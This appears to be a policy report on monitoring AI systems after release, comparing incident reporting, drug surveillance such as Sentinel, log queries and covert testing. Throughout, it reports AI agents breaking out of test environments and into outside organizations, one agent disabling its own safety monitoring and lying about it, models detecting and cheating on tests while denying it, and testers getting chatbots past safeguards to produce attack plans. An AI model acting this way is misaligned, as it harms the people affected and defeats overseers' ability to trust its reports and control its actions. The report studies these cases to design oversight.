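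The same study found that companies' own monitoring had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. It classed 87.5% of those 24 as at least partly compliant with the EU's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders found. This gap is weaker evidence for internal monitoring than it appears, because much of it results from the software counting the way an incident was detected as part of the evidence that monitoring existed. Companies also have reason to keep quiet about problems they find and fix themselves, so the 24 are probably a small and unusual sample.

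The duty on general-purpose models had its first real test in 2026. In July, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office questioned the two companies after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

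Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these events, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and a model that misbehaves during a company's own tests may not be on the market yet. OpenAI filed a serious incident report, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the law required it.

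In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A working reporting system would already have told the Commission the number of incidents.

### Two late warnings

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

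In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Neither case seems to meet California's definition. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was nowhere near catastrophic, and there is no sign that either model was deceiving its developer. New York's law will use the same definition, so it probably wouldn't have helped even if it had been in force. The EU's definition is wider. If an agent exposed patients' records in France, the company might have to report it as a breach of fundamental rights, but the Act doesn't obviously help patients in Australia. Under Australian privacy law, the organization that holds the data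 is generally expected to give notice of a breach, but it may not know that anyone has broken in.

Even a qualifying report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the state's law doesn't require anyone to tell the police department or health agency whose website the model used. For incidents like these, the most useful rule would be a duty to warn the affected organization directly within a few days, even if there was no serious harm. The police could then check whether anyone had acted on the false tip, and Medicare's staff could fix the flaw in the portal.

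California's 15-day deadline also starts only when the company discovers an incident, so a company that takes two months to find a false tip in its logs still has 15 days to report it.

OpenAI has disclosed more than these laws appear to require. By October 16, 2026, it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Because disclosure is voluntary, the company decides what to publish and when, so we can't infer from the number whether OpenAI's agents behave worse than those of a company that publishes nothing.

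Two other cases come much closer to California's deception clause. On October 20, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Whether OpenAI had to report the case depends on whether the behavior showed a "materially" higher catastrophic risk. The company makes that judgment first and has an obvious interest in the answer.

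### What other industries have learned

To find lessons for AI, Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They looked at each system's purpose, who reports to whom, which incidents count, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report. They did not calculate whether the benefits of a reporting system for AI would exceed its costs.

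Some reporting systems are meant to hold companies responsible for harm, and others to help an industry learn from its mistakes. One system rarely does both well, because people will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that might fine them.

In aviation, a neutral agency collects safety reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American airlines and pilots, but NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can describe the mistake to NASA, whose staff remove identifying details before sharing the lesson. With certain exceptions, the FAA can't use the report to punish the pilot. ASRS has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975.

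American railroads tried to copy aviation's reporting system, again with NASA receiving the reports. Only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, so trust in NASA was evidently not enough to persuade most of them. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and already guard technical information. Labor unions help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs, but AI companies have almost no unions. AI engineers would also have less to gain from reporting. A pilot who reports a mistake gains some protection against losing a license, while an AI engineer has no license to lose and may worry more about being fired or sued.

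Compulsory reporting removes the need to persuade companies to join. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average, perhaps because companies took more care. But their effect depends heavily on how they word the threshold for reporting. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had stolen the encryption key too. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole. Car manufacturers have also exploited vague rules by telling regulators that a problem was not a safety defect, and one later recalled its cars for the same problem.

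If the threshold for mandatory reporting is too high, the government loses most of the evidence. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A rule covering only deaths and disasters would have missed nearly all of them. But a very low threshold would overwhelm staff with complaints about minor faults. A sensible compromise is to require companies to report serious harm and let anyone report near misses voluntarily without punishment.

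Confidentiality can encourage people to report incidents. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers could not obtain the report for a lawsuit. Companies that fear lawsuits may also write less down. But if nobody knows who sent a report, investigators can't ask them follow-up questions. For this reason, a confidential system, in which the recipient knows the reporter's name and keeps it private, is usually better than a fully anonymous one. It is less appropriate for reports that companies are required to file, because the regulator needs to know whom to hold responsible.

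### The case for adverse event reporting

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a Stanford University paper, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) argue that the US should build a system for reporting harm from AI before trying to settle how to regulate it. Politicians disagree about which dangers are real, companies know far more than regulators, and agencies have little money. The US government's AI safety institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024. Licensing or auditing every important system would be expensive, while a reporting system could start small and show where stricter rules are needed.

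One proposal is based on a review of 21 studies of existing reporting systems and a comparison of the designs of 11 systems. At first, developers would have to report a short list of severe events, and anyone could voluntarily report lesser harms. Officials would review the list regularly as the technology changed. California has expanded its data breach law in this way, adding new kinds of sensitive information, such as biometric data, over time. Companies that reported promptly and honestly would get some legal protection, unless they had been willfully negligent.

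Gailmard and colleagues would also have existing agencies receive the reports where possible. Reports about AI in a medical device would go to the FDA, for instance, and reports about AI in aviation to ASRS. This should spare companies from reporting the same event to several offices, which is already a problem in cybersecurity, where Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal reporting requirements across 22 agencies. But general chatbots don't clearly fall under any one agency. A single office could receive all the reports and pass each to the right agency, as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center does for oil spills and railroad accidents.

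Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal has limits. As with drugs, the government would need separate figures on use, and people would not report harms they did not recognize. A new reporting system would have to work with those already in place. Starting with a short list of severe events could also leave out existing harms such as biased decisions, which may affect many people without producing a dramatic incident.

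Investigating the reports would also take experts, as it does for drugs, and an agency with a budget of $10 million a year could not look into many.

### What a report form should ask

Drug companies must file a report once they have four basic facts, and a form for reporting harm from AI should also accept short first reports. The form could require only the reporter's contact details, the product's name, the approximate date, and a description of what happened. The AI company would then add the facts that a user can't know.

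| Question | What a user can say | What the company should add |
|---|---|---|
| Which system was it? | Product, date, and conversation code if there is one | Model version, system prompt, tools and filters at the time |
| What happened? | A description, and the conversation if the user agrees to share it | A log of the system's actions, including any outside websites it used |
| What harm followed? | Injury, lost money, exposed data, or a near miss | Other people or organizations that the same fault may have affected |
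| Who knows about it? | Whether the user told the company, a doctor or the police | When the company discovered it, and when it warned those affected |
| How common is it? | Whether it has happened to the user before | Similar cases in its logs, and the number of conversations that version handled |
| Is it still happening? | Whether the user can make it happen again | What the company changed, and whether it tested the change |

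The question about who knows would have been the most important one in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases. From the answer, a regulator could have seen at once that a company had known about an intrusion for weeks without warning the victim.

Companies shouldn't wait to report an incident until they can answer every question about it. Wei and Heim suggest reporting severe incidents in phases, with a short notice soon after discovery and the investigation's results later. The first notice to the police about the Philadelphia tip could have included just which message was false and when it arrived.

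The form also has to be where people will find it. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported problems with products went to the retailer or service provider and 26% to the manufacturer, but only 10% to a government agency. Most chatbot users who complain will probably go to the company too. A government could therefore require companies to put a report button inside the product and forward serious cases. It should also keep its own form open for people who don't trust the company to pass on their reports.

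## Records of actual use

Reports of side effects did little to expose the heart attacks that Vioxx caused. In *active surveillance*, a regulator looks for harm without waiting for a patient or doctor to suspect the product. It searches records kept for other purposes, such as insurance claims, and compares people who used the product with similar people who didn't.

### The Vioxx case

The FDA approved Vioxx (rofecoxib), an arthritis painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. About 5,000 patients had taken it by then, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes, according to the FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004). In June 2000 the agency received the results of VIGOR, a trial that compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller. Vioxx patients had fewer stomach ulcers, but 0.5% of them had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health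 Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. At first the naproxen explanation prevailed. The new information was not added to the Vioxx label until April 2002.

Another trial, APPROVe, tested whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps, and this one used a placebo. Extra heart attacks and strokes appeared after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30, 2004, without an FDA order. By then more than 80 million people had taken it. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) multiplies that number by the trial's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients to estimate a possible 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes.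 This estimate is crude because many of those people took Vioxx for much less time than the trial patients did.

Insurers and doctors were recording evidence of Vioxx's heart risks while the drug was on sale. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005) used records from the health insurer Kaiser Permanente in California, covering 8,143 cases of serious heart disease among people who had taken Vioxx or related painkillers. The odds of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death were 59% higher on Vioxx than on its main competitor, celecoxib, and about 3.6 times as high at large doses. Naproxen, another of the painkillers, gave no protection. The records ended in December 2001, but the study came out in February 2005, after Merck had withdrawn Vioxx.

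Moslemzadeh and colleagues studied how early British doctors' records could have exposed the cardiovascular risk of Vioxx. They identified 3,218 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. One analysis compared these patients with other Vioxx users of the same age and sex at the same practice. The risk was 18% higher with current use than with past use, and the difference became clear after three years of sales. The other analysis compared the three months before each patient's event with earlier periods for the same patient. It showed a clear risk after two years, more than three years before Vioxx was withdrawn.

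The two-year figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for. When a drug is new, a patient's earlier periods also often fall before the first prescription, which can make the drug look more dangerous than it is. This may partly explain why the estimated risk was nearly fourfold after two years but only 1.8 times over the full five.

### How Sentinel answers a question

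The controversy led Congress to pass a law in 2007 telling the FDA to build an active surveillance system covering 25 million people by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012. The law provided no money for this and didn't require insurers to share data. *The Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons* (2017), a case study based on interviews, describes how FDA staff spent years persuading insurers to take part. Insurers worried about patients' privacy, about lawyers looking for malpractice evidence, and about competitors learning from their data. Kaiser would have refused to join a central database. The FDA therefore left the records with the insurers and sent them its questions.

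Take the arthritis drug with 30 reports of jaundice. To find out whether it really causes more jaundice than an older drug, the FDA would go through these steps:

1. The FDA sends a study design to the Sentinel Operations Center, which the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute leads. The design says which patients to include, which billing codes count as jaundice, and how soon after a prescription it must appear.
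2. The center turns the design into a computer program, usually by adjusting one it has already tested.
3. Each data partner, such as an insurer, downloads the program, reviews it and runs it on its own computers. The same program works everywhere because every partner keeps a copy of its records in a common format. One interviewee in the case study compared this to fire hoses with matching connectors.
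4. Each partner checks the results and returns them over a secure network.
5. The center combines the results and sends them to the FDA, usually without saying which partner supplied which numbers.

The FDA might receive something like this (the numbers are invented):

| | New drug: years of use | New drug: jaundice cases | Older drug: years of use | Older drug: jaundice cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
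| Partner A | 40,000 | 24 | 100,000 | 20 |
| Partner B | 25,000 | 14 | 60,000 | 13 |
| Partner C | 15,000 | 10 | 40,000 | 7 |
| **Total** | **80,000** | **48** | **200,000** | **40** |

The rate is 6 cases per 10,000 years of use for the new drug and 2 for the older one, a ratio of 3 (95% confidence interval about 2.0 to 4.6). The insurers know how many people filled a prescription, so these rates measure patients' actual risk, unlike the ratios from spontaneous reports.

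The Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies* allows partners to send information about individual patients if a question specifically requires more than counts, after removing names, addresses and other direct identifiers. On rare occasions the FDA needs to see part of a patient's medical record to confirm that the harm happened.

### What Sentinel has found

By October 2025, the FDA's Sentinel system held 1.5 billion person-years of data and was still collecting data on 138.7 million people, according to the Sentinel Initiative (2025). Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA used it to evaluate 11 new safety signals. One began with a published case of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker. The agency used Sentinel to see how many children took beta-blockers, why they took them, and how often their blood sugar dropped. It then used this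 and other evidence to approve new label warnings (Sentinel Operations Center, *An Assessment of the Sentinel System*, 2025).

Sentinel can also show that an alarming number of reports is misleading. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received more reports of severe bleeding than expected. All blood thinners can cause bleeding, and doctors may have reported it more often because the drug was new. Data from Sentinel's pilot version showed no more bleeding with dabigatran than with warfarin, the standard treatment.

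But that comparison also illustrates *confounding*, in which a difference between two groups of patients looks like a difference between two drugs. If doctors gave dabigatran mainly to healthier patients, it would look safer than it was. The analysts had difficulty adjusting for such differences, and they didn't check medical records to confirm the bleeds. Insurance claims also contain coding errors, such as a test for a disease recorded as a diagnosis. The claims leave out people who buy a drug without a prescription or never see a doctor about the harm. The FDA has added hospital and clinic records to supply some of the missing clinical detail.

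Sentinel has been much more useful for investigating suspected harms than for finding new ones. The FDA now also uses it to search for unexpected harms from widely used new drugs. By the end of 2024, the agency had investigated alerts from two of these searches and closed both without a full evaluation. Other health databases have a similar record. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* cites a review of more than 2,400 drug safety signals, of which only 2.9% rested on epidemiological data, and most of those had first come to light some other way. A regulator that built a Sentinel for AI would still need reports of harm to know what to look for.

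### Who holds the records for AI

Several companies each hold part of the information a regulator would want about AI. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts this information into three kinds.

| Kind of information | Examples | Where it usually is |
|---|---|---|
| **Model integration and use** | Number of users; volume of use by industry or region; outages | Companies that host models on their servers |
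| **Application use** | What people use a product for; how often it uses tools such as a web browser | Companies that build products on top of a model |
| **Impacts and incidents** | Accidents, near misses, effects on jobs and incomes | Incident reports, surveys and official statistics |

One company may fill several of these roles. OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and runs the product. But when a student practices French with Duolingo Max, both Duolingo and the host of the underlying GPT-4 model receive the conversation.

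Stein and colleagues want governments to link the three kinds of information. For example, applicants with foreign-sounding names might complain that employers' software rejects them. Hosting records might show that hundreds of employers use the same model, and application logs might show that it scores identical résumés differently when the name changes. A complaint about one employer would then be evidence of a fault affecting many employers.

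### What developers have learned from their logs

AI companies already analyze their records on a large scale. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out personal details, and software groups similar summaries. A model then writes a description of each group. The system discards groups with too few users, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Without reading anyone's conversation, Anthropic's analysts can see that many people ask for help with a topic.

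Clio analyzed a million conversations with Claude and found that web and mobile app development was the most common use, at more than 10%. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, it identified the right topic 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are messier than invented ones, and recognizing a topic is easier than recognizing harm. Still, Clio has detected abuse that was invisible in any single conversation, including a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines.

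In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used models to classify messages from more than a million ChatGPT conversations, so that no researcher had to read them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. A change like this might justify new safety tests. The researchers also compared the classifications with people's judgments on about 150 messages from a public collection. The models and people agreed well on whether a message concerned work, but poorly on whether the user seemed satisfied.

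Logs can also be used to count people who would never file a report, so the totals can be much higher than complaints or lawsuits would suggest. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This doesn't mean that ChatGPT made them suicidal, and OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure.

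Companies also publish *threat reports*, which describe misuse that their security teams have found. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. The hackers split the operation into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that they were testing a company's defenses. Only the developer was well placed to connect the attacks with its model. Threat reports describe individual cases, so readers can't learn from them how many attacks the company missed.

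As with OpenAI's published cases of agent misbehavior, each company decides what to count and what to publish, so a regulator can't use these studies to compare products.

### A Sentinel-style query for AI

Suppose a regulator receives several reports that chatbots have encouraged people to stop taking prescribed medicines. It wants to know how common this is and whether some products are worse. A query could work as follows.

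1. The regulator sends the question to an independent center and publishes it.
2. The center writes precise definitions. Telling a user to ask a doctor about stopping a medicine doesn't count, for example, but saying that the user no longer needs it does. It then builds a classifier, a program that sorts conversations, and tests it on invented examples.
3. Each company inspects the classifier and runs it on its own servers, on all conversations about prescribed medicines in a given month.
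4. Company staff with permission to see conversations check a random sample of those that the classifier flagged, because some will be false alarms.
5. The company returns counts for each version of its system, with no text from the conversations. The center combines them and reports to the regulator.

The answers might look like this (again with invented numbers):

| | Conversations about medicines | Flagged | Confirmed on checking | Estimated cases | Cases per 10,000 |
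|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 2,000,000 | 4,000 | 60% | 2,400 | 12 |
| Company B | 1,000,000 | 900 | 50% | 450 | 4.5 |
| Company C | 500,000 | 1,000 | 75% | 750 | 15 |
| **Total** | **3,500,000** | **5,900** | | **3,600** | **10.3** |

Company A has the most cases, but company C has the highest rate. Company C might have worse safeguards, or it might attract more users who already want to stop their medicine, the same kind of confounding as with dabigatran. The center could help distinguish these explanations by comparing only conversations that begin in similar ways. These figures also leave out cases the classifier missed, so staff should check some unflagged conversations.

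The companies would need a common format for their logs, covering the same technical details they would add to a report of harm. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose a similar standard for recording AI use in hospitals, so that hospitals could monitor the same models together without sharing data. In their example, a model occasionally leaves information out of three kinds of medical summary. Each kind has too few errors to reveal a pattern, but together they show that the model fails when its input is too long. Pooling several companies' logs could reveal rare faults in the same way.

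A query like this would be weaker than Sentinel at tracking harm, because insurance records often contain both the drug and the later hospital visit, while a chat log usually ends when the user closes the window. The regulator would learn how often chatbots gave the dangerous advice, but not how many people followed it or fell ill. Linking logs to outside records could help. Chatterji and colleagues linked ChatGPT use to the occupations of about 130,000 users inside a secure system that released results only for groups of at least 100 people. Doing the same with medical records would be possible but much more intrusive, so it should probably require the users' consent.

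### Private conversations and company secrets

The most serious objection is that the state would be searching private conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, often in more detail than they would give a doctor. A program that counts conversations about stopping medicines could just as easily count conversations about planning a protest. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the law on monitoring AI use is less developed than the technology for it.

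Leaving the conversations on the companies' servers answers part of this objection, because officials would receive counts and could not look up a person. AI companies also already scan conversations for misuse, so the query would not subject users to an entirely new kind of reading. But people may reasonably accept a search by a company they chose and object to the same search on behalf of the government. Sentinel's example doesn't fully answer the objection either, because patients don't consent to its studies. *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants*, a recent Sentinel study, needed neither patients' consent nor an ethics board's approval, because it used de-identified claims and counted as public health surveillance.

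The law would therefore have to limit the queries. It could restrict them to a published list of safety harms, forbid police and intelligence agencies from submitting them, and let companies challenge a query in court before running it. The FDA limited Sentinel to safety partly for political reasons, since insurers and the public were more willing to support safety monitoring than comparisons of how well treatments work. A query system would be dangerous under a government that ignored such limits, and keeping the data distributed would only slow the abuse.

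Even counts can reveal private information about one person. Suppose one query finds that 103 users in a small town discussed stopping antidepressants, and a second, which leaves out dentists, finds 102. If the town has one dentist, anyone who sees both answers learns that the dentist discussed stopping antidepressants. A minimum group size of 100 wouldn't prevent this. A better defense is *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to each answer. Noise that is typically about ten in either direction makes almost no difference to a count of 2,400 but hides whether the dentist is among the 103. Each user should add at most one to a count, and the center must limit the number of related queries, because averaging many answers would cancel out the noise.

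Companies would also worry about trade secrets. Stein and colleagues point out that competitors could use figures on use by industry or region to find unserved markets. Sentinel usually hides its partners' names from the FDA, but an AI regulator has to know whose product is giving dangerous advice. The center could give named results to the regulator and publish only totals. But if only two companies take part, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. Complete secrecy is also risky, because confidential monitoring in other industries has sometimes let commercial interests conflict with public safety.

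### Missing logs and dishonest answers

Some business customers pay for *zero retention*, under which the AI company doesn't store their conversations. A hospital or bank may insist on this. The company could run the classifier while it handles each conversation and store only a running count. That would preserve the customer's privacy, but someone would have to decide in advance what to count. If reports of a new harm arrived in June, the company couldn't tell from the counts how often it had happened in May.

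Open-weight models, which anyone can download, leave a larger gap in the records. Many people use them through cloud companies, which could answer queries like any other host. But when someone runs a model on a private computer, no company has a log. Volunteers could donate conversations that show ordinary use, but criminals are unlikely to do so. For these models, a regulator would have to rely more on reports from victims.

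The companies might also cheat. Sentinel's partners are mostly insurers, which don't make the drugs and have little to lose if one proves dangerous. An AI company would be searching for faults in its own product. It could run the query on an unusually safe version of its model, tell its staff to be lenient when checking flagged conversations, or quietly drop some of them. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI in use and found that 15 already have a commercial technical basis, but that assessment holds only if the company running the model cooperates.

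Planted conversations would catch some of this. Before a query, the center's staff could use ordinary accounts to hold 50 conversations that its own copy of the classifier flags. The company would have to submit a sealed record of how it classified every conversation, so that it couldn't change the results later. Inspectors would then look up the 50. If the company had secretly dropped one in ten flagged conversations at random, the chance that it dropped none of the 50 would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

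A company that recognized the test accounts could treat them honestly and still cheat on the rest, so the center would need to vary the accounts and make them look like those of ordinary customers. Inspectors could also recheck a random sample of real flagged conversations on the company's premises, without taking copies away. This would give a few outsiders access to private conversations, so the law should require them to keep the contents secret and log which conversations they open.

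## Government tests of products already in use

An AI company could answer a regulator's questions with an unusually safe version of its product. Volkswagen did much the same with cars.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable exhaust sensors to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. Two were Volkswagens that had met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

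The Volkswagens contained software that recognized the official test. During the test, a car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. When the software detected these conditions, it ran the pollution controls fully, and at other times it cut them back. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and in December 2014 recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator then tested updated cars, found that they still polluted too much, and kept asking why. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. It had sold about 11 million cars with the software.

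The European Union was already preparing an on-road test when the scandal broke. It required the test for new types of car from September 2017 and for all new cars two years later, while keeping the laboratory test. Conditions vary more on the road than in a laboratory, so the rules at first let a car emit up to 2.1 times the limit in the road test. EU countries must now also check at least one vehicle already on the market for every 40,000 new registrations.

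### Models that recognize a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Test conversations often contain clues, such as an invented company with a bland name or an unusually easy chance to misbehave. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned being tested in about 13% of the conversations in one automated audit. The model probably detected tests more often than that, because it can detect a test without mentioning it. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to detecting tests, some kinds of bad behavior became more common.

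Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test-cheating software on purpose, but a model can learn to cheat on tests during training without anyone intending it. An honest developer may therefore not know that its test results are too good, and asking the model is not a reliable way to find out. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

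A developer can also give testers a different version of a product from the one it releases to the public. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and it came second. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and the version people could download was a different one.

If a government tester opens an ordinary account, the company doesn't know which customer to treat specially. An ordinary account does much less to stop the model from recognizing the test, because the model reads the conversation and an obviously artificial question shows that it is a test. A good test of a released AI system therefore needs both an ordinary account and a conversation that a real customer might have.

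### Testing the whole product

A test of the model alone also leaves out the production scaffolding, any part of which can make the product safer or more dangerous.

| Part | How it can reduce risk | How it can add risk |
|---|---|---|
| **System prompt** | Tells the model to refuse some requests or to refer people to a doctor | Tells the model to be agreeable, so that it goes along with a bad idea |
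| **Tools** | Let the model look up a fact instead of guessing | Let it send messages, spend money or change files |
| **Memory** | Lets the product notice a worrying pattern over several days | Carries a user's false belief into later conversations |
| **Retrieval** | Bases answers on trusted documents | Brings in a document with wrong or malicious instructions |
| **Filters** | Block a harmful answer that the model has already written | Block useful help, such as advice for someone in crisis |
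| **Account checks** | Keep out children and people whom the company has banned | Give trusted customers looser rules, which a thief can use by stealing an account |
| **Rate limits** | Slow down someone who is trying many harmful requests | Cut off a user halfway through an emergency |

These parts also affect one another. A model that gives poor medical advice from memory may do better with a search tool, or it may find a website that recommends something worse. Testers therefore can't predict how the whole product will behave from separate tests of the model, the tool and the filter.

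### How a test program could work

In the earlier example, several people report that chatbots encouraged them to stop taking prescribed medicines. Searching company logs could show how often this happens in ordinary conversations. A government test could show how easily it happens, whether it depends on the product's settings, and whether a fix has worked.

Testers start with the reports when choosing scenarios. They might write 20 conversations, each with a different patient, medicine and reason for wanting to stop taking it, and vary the wording so that the model can't match a known test. Before they begin, they write down what counts as a failure and when they will stop testing. Otherwise they could keep testing until they found something alarming and forget how long it took.

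**Choose the access.** Testers can use three kinds.

| Access | What it shows best | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Covert account** | How the product treats an ordinary customer | Which part failed, and which safeguards ran |
| **Declared account**, which the company knows about | How the product responds to thousands of attempts, without bans getting in the way | Whether other customers get the same product |
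| **Copy with logs**, on which testers can switch parts off | Why the product failed | Whether the copy matches the live product |

**Repeat each conversation.** Answers vary from one run to the next. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of failing, the chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 2% chance per attempt and 50 attempts, this is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

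If a fault appears in 2% of attempts, 50 attempts have about a 64% chance of revealing it at least once. Testers need 149 attempts to raise that chance to 95%. Testing 20 conversations on each of five products would then take 14,900 attempts, which is feasible with software but not by hand.

At a 2% failure rate, a patient who asks once is unlikely to get a bad answer, but someone who wants a harmful answer and asks 50 times will probably get one. The failure rate per conversation is therefore the useful measure for accidental harm, while the useful measure for deliberate misuse is how much time and skill an attacker needs.

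Two people should grade each conversation without knowing which product it came from, and a pharmacist or doctor should settle disagreements. The graders need to read the whole conversation, because ten replies that each look acceptable can together convince a patient not to take insulin.

**Trace the fault.** This step needs the copy with logs. Testers run the same conversations on the full product and then again with one part switched off. With invented numbers, the results for 1,000 attempts at each setting might be:

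| Setting | Failures |
|---|---|
| Full product | 30 |
| Without the system prompt | 31 |
| Without the filter | 90 |
| Without web search | 8 |

Web search seems to cause most of the failures, perhaps by finding websites hostile to the medicine. The filter catches about two-thirds of the bad answers, and the system prompt makes no visible difference. A covert tester would have seen only the 30 failures and might have blamed the model.

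The agency privately sends the company the conversations, with the date and account, and says how soon it expects a repair. If people are in immediate danger, the agency also warns the public, but leaves out anything that would help someone repeat a deliberate attack.

Volkswagen's recall is a good reason to retest a product after a company says it has fixed a problem, rather than take its word. Testers should repeat the old conversations and add new ones, since the company may have blocked only the exact wording it received. By the rule of three, they would need about 1,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate on such conversations was below 0.3%.

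### GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has carried out the best-known covert test of live chatbots. In spring 2026 it tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which it had identified as the four most used AI platforms. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the two scenarios GAO chose after talking to experts: a bombing intended to kill many people, and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. In the report, it calls the platforms A, B, C and D and doesn't identify them.

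*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They started with free accounts and later paid for three of the services to get higher usage limits. They would end a test when a platform gave them potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

Each of the four platforms took less than 12 hours to give GAO information that the agency judged good enough to plan and carry out an attack. The platforms' safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them with techniques that GAO calls common. GAO withheld the details to prevent misuse.

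GAO investigators checked the answers through research, surveillance and advice from the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Mascaro's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that they found mistakes. One plan had roads in the wrong place, and another did not account for walls that would have blocked the view. GAO built no weapon, and safety and time constraints kept it from checking every step. "Viable" here means that someone could probably carry out the plan, not that the attack would succeed.

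Perhaps the most useful finding for test designers is that GAO's prepared prompts failed. Brinsa writes that the investigators took the prompts from NIST, the research organization MITRE and academic studies, and that all four platforms resisted them. The investigators succeeded only after they moved beyond the prepared prompts. A government test limited to those prompts would have found no failures in any of the four products.

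The companies did not dispute the basic finding, but they had reservations. Mascaro reports that Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, and said it took the finding seriously but could not verify it. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was improving safety with each release. All four told GAO they had strengthened their models or safeguards since the tests. They may well have, but only repeating the tests would show whether the changes were enough.

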